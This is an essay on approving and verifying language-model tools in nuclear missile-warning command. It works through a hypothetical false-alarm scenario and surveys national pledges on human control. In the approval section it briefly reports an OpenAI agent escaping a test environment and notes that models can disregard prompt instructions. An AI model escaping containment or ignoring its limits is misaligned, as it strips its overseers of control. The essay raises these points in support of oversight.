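The table lists the steps in a possible order. "Rule" means an existing public rule, "proposal" means a published idea that the government has not adopted, and "inference" means a step that follows from the evidence on accidents, sensors and human judgement. Several steps have more than one label.

| Step | Status | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the task and compare alternatives | Proposal | The unit that wants the tool |
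| 2. Clear the data, including any Restricted Data | Rule | The agencies that control the data |
| 3. Permit the system on the network | Rule | Authorising official |
| 4. Certify the tool or approve the change to the warning system | Rule; its use for a language model is an inference | The armed service, or STRATCOM's control boards |
| 5. List permitted questions and forbidden outputs | Inference, from a proposal for bounded roles | Missile-warning manager |
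| 6. Name eligible users and shifts | Inference | The command centre's director |
| 7. Test against limits fixed in advance | Proposal | Testers outside the unit |
| 8. Check independence from other warning channels | Inference, from the practice of dual phenomenology | Missile-warning manager |
| 9. Choose how to show uncertainty | Inference | Testers and watch officers |
| 10. Set up logs and audits | Proposal | An inspector outside the unit |
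| 11. Prepare a fallback | Proposal; the drills are an inference | The command centre's director |
| 12. Approve again after a change | Proposal for a new function; inference for a model update | Everyone whose earlier decision the change affects |

The first step is to check whether a simpler upgrade, a reorganisation or a change of doctrine could bring similar benefits at lower risk, as the Federation of American Scientists' workshop report recommends. If so, the process can end there. For example, if officers mainly need to find notices of planned rocket launches, an ordinary search tool may be enough, and it can only return notices that exist.

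A vague purpose such as "support situational awareness" would leave the permitted questions open. A usable approval would list them, for example:

- Which notices of planned launches cover this place and time?
- Which sensors that could see this area are out of service?
- Which earlier detections at this location had a known cause?

The tool should not estimate the chance of an attack, guess at intentions, call a warning confirmed or recommend a response. An instruction in the prompt would not enforce these limits well, because a model can disregard it and a worried officer can rephrase the question. Replacing the text box with fixed buttons and limiting answers to extracts from the original messages would enforce them better. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* calls for layered barriers that keep AI tools away from data and functions outside their authorised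 role. It cites an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment as a reason not to rely only on assurances about a model's behaviour.

A tool can also move into a riskier role without any change to its software. Hayes explains that the 2011 instruction treats warnings of short-range missile attacks on forces abroad differently from warnings of a strategic attack. Regional commanders accept more false reports to get faster warnings, because their troops need to take cover. For strategic warning, the instruction leaves "little room for error". An AI tool with an acceptable false-alarm rate for troops in the Gulf could be dangerous at NORAD, so success in the Gulf should not count as approval for use at NORAD.

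Eligible users would be officers who are on the duty roster for that shift, have passed the screening for nuclear posts and have trained on the current version of the model. Ankit Panda, in a paper that accompanies the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable report, argues that the screening programme will need to expand as AI spreads into nuclear command. The screening should arguably cover the engineers who can alter the model's instructions, since one engineer could affect every shift. The approval should also name a deputy in case the supervising officer can't be reached.

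Test evidence is of little use if officials choose the standard after seeing the results. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, recommends that agencies set their expectations before testing and write acceptable failure rates into prototype contracts. Testing rules for nuclear forces already offer a precedent. According to Hayes, STRATCOM's testing instruction rates one radio link to the missile silos as satisfactory at 99 percent connectivity and unacceptable below 96 percent. A service that cannot run enough weapons tests must apply for a waiver, state the risk and explain how it will reduce that risk.

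The instruction does not include the measures that AI would need, such as the reliability of an algorithm, and Hayes cannot tell from public documents whether STRATCOM has added them. For a summarising tool, the important measure would be how often it leaves out a report that would have changed an officer's mind. Testers could plant such a report among hundreds of others and observe officers using the tool late in a long shift. But Shanahan points out that no current simulation captures all of nuclear command during a real crisis, so testing can give good reason to reject a tool but can justify only a limited approval.

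To check independence, engineers must trace which data the tool receives and which other displays depend on the tool. This may be hard in an old system. General John Hyten told Congress in 2019 that he had never lost contact with the nuclear forces in 27 months as STRATCOM commander, but that he could not effectively explain why the system worked so well. The second source must also be available in time. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* pairs infrared sensors with nuclear detonation sensors, but a detonation sensor can confirm an attack only after a weapon has exploded. An officer who wants earlier confirmation needs a radar track, and the AI tool should not process both that track and the satellite report.

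Routine duplicate messages could also make one detection look like two independent ones. Warning data travel over both a fast peacetime link and a slower backup link, and existing software deletes the second copy. If a language model received the messages before this deletion, it could describe the two copies as matching reports.

To convey uncertainty, the screen could show how many messages the tool searched, which sources it could not reach, and whether "no notice found" means the archive held no notice or the search failed. It should not show a percentage, because nobody could calibrate one. Officers should also record their own reading before seeing the tool's result, though this has not always stopped people from following bad advice.

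The log should record the question, the model version, the messages searched, the answer and what the officer did next. Air Force Materiel Command, which equips the Air Force, plans to enter all its AI uses in a central register, according to ExecutiveGov. A register can show that a summarising tool exists, but auditors need a record of each use to find out whether it misled anyone.

The fallback should be the procedure officers used before the tool arrived, and they need to practise it. For example, one shift in four might run without the tool. If an answer took more than 30 seconds, the officer would carry on without it.

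Re-approval is the easiest step to neglect. Under the drone memorandum, the services need not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. That rule is sensible for a radar or a jammer, but officials should presume that retraining a language model is a material change, because it can alter answers to questions that the new training did not cover. New instructions or a new type of source should also trigger tests. Daily messages should not, because constant testing would keep the tool out of service. The old version would stay in use until the new one had passed.

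### A request at 03:00 with an approved tool

A U.S. Space Force (2022) directive assigns Space Warning units to run missile-warning sensors for the national warning network. In a hypothetical case with illustrative times, an infrared satellite registers a bright source over the Norwegian Sea at 03:00. It lasts 40 seconds, which is shorter than a long-range missile's normal burn. No radar has a track. The watch officer has about 200 text messages on sensor faults, weather and planned launches, and wants a language model to summarise anything relevant.

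Most of the checks were finished months earlier. The data owners confirmed that the message archive contains no Restricted Data and that everyone on the watch may see its contents. The authorising official approved the system for use on that network, and the service ruled that the tool did not need nuclear certification because it could not affect a weapon or an order. STRATCOM's control board approved the change to the warning procedure. Testers measured how often the tool missed a notice they had planted, and engineers confirmed that it receives no radar data.

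The officer first reports the detection by the normal procedure, because the tool must not delay a warning. By 03:01 the officer has also written down an initial view, "possible launch, short burn". The software checks that the officer is on the roster and that the approved version is installed. The officer cannot type "Is this an attack?", but can press the button for notices of planned launches.

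After 20 seconds the screen shows an extract from a notice about a Norwegian research rocket due to fly that night. It also shows a fault on one of the satellite's detectors and a message that the tool could not reach the weather archive. A second officer opens the original notice and sees that the planned launch site is 300 kilometres from the detection. At 03:03 they report a possible harmless explanation that does not fully match the detection, and ask a radar site to watch the area.

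The tool's search was useful, and a similar one might have helped the Russian radar crew in the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995. But the notice is not enough reason to cancel the warning, since an adversary could announce a harmless launch to disguise an attack. The search also did not help confirm what the satellite detected. If the tool had failed at 03:01, the officers would have made the same first report and called the same radar site. An auditor can later use the log to check whether the tool missed anything.

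### The same request with an unapproved tool

A request to use a public chatbot would fail immediately, because typing a classified detection into one would be an unauthorised disclosure. Staff would be more tempted to use a general assistant already installed on the classified network, because they use it for memos and meeting notes and it would probably produce a fluent summary within seconds.

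| Check | The general assistant at 03:00 | What would be needed |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and alternatives | Nobody has defined the task | A written purpose and a comparison with ordinary search |
| Classification | Acceptable, if the network's level covers the messages | Confirmation of each user's need to know |
| Restricted Data | Nobody knows whether its archive holds any | A review by the data's owners |
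| Permission to operate | Covers office work | A new decision by the authorising official |
| Certification or warning control | No review | A ruling by the service or a control board |
| Questions and outputs | Accepts any question and may answer "probably an attack" | A restricted interface |
| Users and shifts | Anyone with an account | Training and a roster entry |
| Test evidence | None on warning messages | Hundreds or thousands of trials |
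| Independence | Nobody has traced its sources | An engineering study |
| Uncertainty | Confident prose with no list of missing sources | A new display |
| Logging | May store the prompt, but not the officer's response | An agreed record |
| Fallback | The normal procedure still exists | Practice in returning to it |
| Version | May have changed last week | A fixed version that testers have examined |

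A senior officer could supply some of these things by telephone, such as confirmation that a colleague may see a message. Rank cannot supply the test evidence. Suppose the watch team tried the assistant on old detections with known causes, at one minute each, and it made no errors. With 95 percent confidence, the highest error rate still compatible with that result is:

highest error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of trials)

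| Trials without an error | Time needed | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 minutes | about 45% |
| 300 | 5 hours | about 1% |
| 3,000 | 50 hours | about 0.1% |

An assistant that answered perfectly for five minutes could still be wrong nearly half the time. The test would also use five minutes of the half hour or less before a missile could land. Even the Pentagon's accelerated process for drone defences aims to take days or weeks, and it applies to systems that have already passed their tests.

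Even when so much is at stake, an imperfect AI summary can be worse than none, because automation bias makes it difficult for people to disregard a summary they have read. Reading it also takes time that the watch officer could spend calling the radar site. And if the summary reached the conference as a "staff assessment", the participants would not know that they should discount it.

In a crisis that lasts for days, faster approval might be reasonable for some work. Officials could spend two days testing a tool that searches old intelligence reports, restrict it to one team, and have other analysts reread the original reports. Before the crisis began, they would still need to decide who could approve such an exception, because commanders under pressure would otherwise choose both the tool and the standard for judging it.

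At 03:00 the supervisor should refuse the request for the unapproved assistant, and the officer should go back to the direct sensor readings and the telephone. The supervisor should log the refusal and send the request to the missile-warning manager after the shift. If several crews ask for help finding launch notices, the manager has good reason to start the approval process, perhaps for an ordinary search tool first.

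## International commitments and how they could be checked

Careful approval of AI tools protects a state from its own mistakes but not from those of its rivals, since a false alarm in Moscow or Beijing could also start a nuclear war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly said that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. Their statements differ in what they cover, and none includes a way for other states to check compliance.

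### What states have promised

The table draws on a list of pledges that the Arms Control Association last reviewed in July 2026. The last column gives an interpretation of how each pledge would apply to a model like the hypothetical one at NORAD, which labels a warning "97 percent likely to be an attack" for officers.

| State | Text | Main promise | Does it cover the warning model? |
|---|---|---|---|
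| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times | Not clearly |
| United States, United Kingdom, France | Joint working paper, August 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, if the output is critical |
| United States, China | Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
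| Russia | Comment to the UN, December 2024 | Human control over weapons and military equipment that use AI | Perhaps, as "military equipment" |
| China | Arms control white paper, November 2025 | Human responsibility, and human control of "all relevant weapons systems" | Probably not, because the model is not a weapon |
| India | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | Human control of "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Not clearly |
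| Russia | Report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement in the nuclear field | Perhaps, but it names no step |
| Pakistan | Comment to the UN on military AI | Support for "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons | No |

Only the 2022 working paper and later texts that borrow its wording expressly cover the information a decision is based on. The British strategy promises political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which does not rule out such use. Su and colleagues report that when a member of the House of Lords asked in 2025 about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the Ministry of Defence answered that research into the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way.

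The Biden–Xi statement is narrower. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the Biden White House, told ChinaTalk that the United States had spent a couple of years seeking it. He considered it a win that both governments put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, but added, "I wouldn't call it an agreement." The two leaders defined no terms and created no duty to report. China could feed satellite data into a model and show Xi the result without breaking the promise, as long as Xi made the decision. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, observes that the statement addressed the question most people think of first, whether leaders might let a machine decide to start a nuclear war.

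India's wording, "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", might also cover raising the alert level or moving warheads. The Arms Control Association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea, and North Korea's law on automatic retaliation suggests that it takes the opposite approach.

### Russia's objection to "meaningful human control"

In its 2024 comment, Russia accepted human control as an "important constraint" on weapons that use AI, and said that the person who decides to use force bears responsibility for it. But it argued that international law does not clearly define several popular terms, including "meaningful human control", "forms and degree of human involvement", and technical qualities such as reliability and explainability, and it opposed putting them into international agreements. Russia would rather recognise several ways of exercising control, without an international standard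 for how much control is enough.

Su and colleagues report that Russia has called talks on governing military AI premature because states lack a common understanding. Russia is right that the terms are vague, and Americans have the same difficulty with "in the loop". But vague terms are normally a reason to negotiate definitions, and states would have trouble reaching a common understanding without talks. Russia's own promise of a "decisive role" for people, which the Arms Control Association quotes from a machine translation, is no easier to apply.

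Russia's officers have also left open the possibility of changing their position. General Sergei Karakaev, who commands the land-based missile forces, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He explained that his force had not fully studied the AI it was introducing, even for some routine operations. His objection depends on the state of the technology, whereas the Biden–Xi sentence has no such condition. A shared text would also have to avoid the phrase "meaningful human control", which Pakistan has endorsed and Russia rejects.

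### Summits, resolutions and conferences

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) bring governments together outside the United Nations. Participants at the 2024 summit in South Korea produced a "Blueprint for Action" that repeats the 2022 language on informing and executing decisions. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it, so Pakistan has accepted a broader principle there than in its comment to the UN. Spain hosted the next summit in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's list, reviewed five months later, cites the 2024 blueprint but no newer nuclear pledge from these summits.

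Some people who want fewer nuclear weapons have reservations about the principle of human control over their use. When the United States sought other governments' support for its 2023 political declaration on military AI, officials from states without nuclear weapons questioned a sentence on human control. Some feared that it would make a human decision to use the weapons seem legitimate. According to Su and colleagues, the updated declaration omitted the sentence.

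The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, on 24 December 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The United States, Britain and France sponsored the draft, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (United Nations). Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a similar text on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. This time the United States voted no, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The American delegation said the resolution risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology".

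That text became resolution 80/58 and led to the first UN meeting devoted to military AI, in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). The meeting was an informal exchange of views, open to non-governmental organisations as well as states.

On the same day in November 2025, the First Committee approved a separate resolution on AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. According to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, Mexico proposed it, and Argentina and Burundi were among the opponents. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea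 voted no, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is not legally binding. In it, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole, not only the launch decision. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It says these states should then voluntarily tell other states how they implement those policies, without harming national security.

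According to Mennesson and Harjani, Russia argued that the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3. The resolution does mention benefits, but only for disarmament tasks such as verification. Pakistan thought the resolution neglected risks outside NC3 and overlooked differences in how states run their systems and disclose information about them. India also abstained, though two months later in Geneva it promised human control. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds the same basic conviction in the resolution and India's Geneva statement, and argues that common rules are difficult because states' security situations differ.

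The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for autumn 2026. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which could also have produced a common text, ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The American and Russian reports to the conference therefore remain separate national statements. On 4 December, at a meeting the nuclear powers did not attend, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called for human control of all such weapons, according to Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

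Talks among the nuclear powers have hardly begun. After the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, a US official suggested arms control talks among the five permanent members of the Security Council, SpaceWar reported. China said it was unfair to expect it to join three-way talks with the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are much larger. In July the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice.

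After President Trump met Xi in Washington, the United States announced on 25 September a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. It is unclear whether nuclear command is on the agenda.

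### Why inspectors could not simply look

Arms control inspectors have traditionally counted missiles, bombers and silos, which are large, take years to build and are partly visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists warns that states may have no comparable way to verify human control over each other's nuclear weapons.

An AI model is stored as a file, so a government can copy it in minutes, delete it before an inspection and restore it afterwards. If inspectors made four surprise one-day visits a year and a state used a forbidden tool only during a ten-day crisis, the chance of at least one visit falling during the crisis would be about 11 percent. The chance would be lower in practice, because a government in a nuclear crisis would probably turn inspectors away.

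Inspectors could use a digital fingerprint to confirm that the model on a warning centre's computer was the one the state had declared. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single character in the file would almost certainly change the code. This could help only a little, because inspectors would still be unable to find a second model in another building or prove that officers were getting their information from the declared one. Every legitimate update would also produce a new fingerprint, and the state would have to explain what had changed.

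Secrecy is the second difficulty. To judge whether officers can check a model's output, an inspector would need to know which sensors feed it, which displays bypass it and how long a message takes to arrive. An enemy could use the same facts to blind the sensors, fake a launch or time an attack. These risks would be greatest for states with few weapons and a single main command post, which helps explain Pakistan's complaint about disclosure.

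Even an inspector with full access could observe only the procedure, not whether an officer had weighed the evidence or followed the software out of habit. Inspections of NC3 would also miss much of the information that reaches a leader in a slow crisis, because it comes from ordinary intelligence systems.

### Alternatives to inspection

Because of these obstacles, most proposals rely on what states tell each other. The least demanding would be to agree on shared definitions. Su and colleagues suggest discussing human control in nuclear settings separately from the long-running UN talks on autonomous weapons, and working through specific functions. Diplomats could ask whether a person must check a warning against a second sensor before it goes to the leader, rather than debate what counts as "meaningful" control. That question has a yes or no answer, which might address part of Russia's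 objection. The talks would reveal how each state divides up its launch procedure but little about its equipment. A state could cheat by describing a tool as advisory when its officers always follow it. Shared definitions would still reduce honest misunderstandings, which are likely when China and the United States mean different things by "NC3".

States could also declare functions that they will never give to AI. NTI would rule out automated retaliatory launch and considers fully autonomous nuclear weapons highly risky. Su and colleagues propose an international ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons. Their ban would include any autonomous vehicle that could carry either a nuclear or a conventional weapon, so that a state could not evade it by calling the vehicle conventional. They believe that no fully autonomous nuclear weapon is in operation yet, though Russia is reportedly developing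 the Poseidon torpedo. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told ChinaTalk that he would be comfortable with this limit for the foreseeable future.

An enemy could infer from such a declaration that destroying the leadership might prevent retaliation, so a state that fears this would hesitate to make one. Cheating would be easy, because the same launch software could have a hidden setting that skips the human step. But a secret automatic system is a poor deterrent because enemies don't know about it. A state that cheated would accept most of the risk of a mistaken launch for little of the benefit, unless it also wanted to reassure its own leaders that they need not fire early. States would be more tempted to cheat with software that analyses warnings, because faster analysis helps a state even if nobody else knows about it.

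Exchanges on testing would let specialists compare how they look for faults. Su and colleagues suggest that states which already cooperate could develop common ways of assessing AI risks, and cite past cooperation on the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. States would show how seriously they take the problem by sharing their methods, but detailed results could reveal to an enemy which attacks their software fails to detect.

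A state could also report only its best results. Suppose its model leaves out an important report in 1 case out of 100. A batch of 300 test cases would contain three such errors on average, but would have about a 5 percent chance of containing none. If the state ran 20 batches, it would have about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one perfect batch, which it could present as typical. Announcing each batch in advance would make the others harder to hide. Both sides could also test their software on the same invented cases, modelled on known false alarms such as the moon echoes of 1960 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995. A state could still train its model on those cases, so a good score would be weaker evidence that the model is reliable than a bad score would be that it is unreliable.

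Incident notification has the best precedents. Su and colleagues point to the 1972 Soviet–American agreement on incidents at sea and the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities, and recommend adapting existing crisis hotlines to AI. A government might report that an AI error had caused a false warning, or that an autonomous vessel had strayed towards the other side's submarines. The United States and China could send such reports through their September channel.

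A rule requiring states to report false alarms would be harder to check than one covering collisions at sea, where each navy can see much of what the other does and hiding a collision is pointless. Outsiders can't see a false alarm inside a command centre unless bombers start their engines or aircraft take off. A state could therefore hide most incidents, blame a person for a software fault, or send a false notice to cover a real attack. Full reporting would also reveal how well a state's sensors work. In 1979 the United States held 78 conferences on possible missile threats, and a list of their causes would have been useful to Soviet planners. A workable rule might cover only incidents that led to visible military movement.

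Launch notices also have to reach the right people in time. Norway's warning in 1995 never reached the Russian radar crew. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, cited by Su and colleagues, said that in May 2025 Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead. A hotline call could not help in that time, so neighbours would need to agree beforehand which missiles never carry nuclear warheads, and each would have to believe the other.

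A government can be transparent without any international agreement by publishing its policy, naming the office that approves AI tools and reporting how many are in use. Resolution 80/23 asks for something similar, and the Arms Control Association wants regular reports with independent audits. Because the state chooses what to reveal, this is the safest option for it and the easiest to abuse. It could, for example, publish a strict rule and keep the exceptions in a classified annex. Publishing a policy still lets outsiders see when a state backs away from it. The United States withdrew a prohibition on AI in this role in June 2026, and outsiders know this only because the Biden administration had published the prohibition. They could not notice a similar change in China or Russia.

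### What an unverifiable pledge is worth

Sceptics think governments give up little by pledging not to do something they would avoid anyway. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to a machine, and that the danger comes from arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines. An article in War on the Rocks similarly warns that ruling out a machine takeover "does little to reduce the real risks" of an unintended launch. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) says the main international efforts do not adequately address AI decision support. Two experts quoted by Su and colleagues call such commitments "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states add benchmarks and rules.

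These criticisms are strong against the Biden–Xi statement, which doesn't cover the information a leader sees. They are weaker against the 2022 working paper, which does, although the states that submitted it have never said which actions count as critical. The claim that nobody would automate a launch is also overstated. North Korean law may provide for it, Russia may still operate Perimeter, and serious American strategists have proposed an automatic mode.

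The case for the pledges depends on how officials use them later. McGuire recalled suggesting in mid-2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon staff found the idea odd, and in his account a sentence on it got into the 2022 posture review almost because they had more important things to argue about. By the end of 2024, Xi had agreed to a shorter version with Biden, and governments at the South Korean summit had adopted the version that covers informing and executing nuclear decisions. The UN General Assembly then cited the Chinese, American, British and French pledges in resolution 80/23. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that the statements were "modest progress" towards agreement among nuclear-armed states.

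A pledge can also influence what a government buys. If policy requires a person to approve each alert, a programme manager can write that requirement into a contract, and companies have less reason to design products without the approval step. Managers could cite the American prohibition of 2024, though it lasted less than two years. There is no comparable public evidence from China or Russia, so the effect on procurement there is a guess.

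Honest officials can cite a pledge of human control when arguing against a careless project in their own government, but the pledge gives a rival almost no assurance. A state that stopped protecting its command system because China or Russia had promised human control would make a serious mistake. Governments can accept such promises as a starting point for talks without changing their forces because of them.

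In the new dialogue, American negotiators could ask China to extend the sentence Xi has already accepted to cover actions critical to "informing" the decision, and to give one example of such an action. An example would give the two governments a specific function to discuss, which they have not had so far in public. A refusal would not prove that China relies on AI for attack warning.
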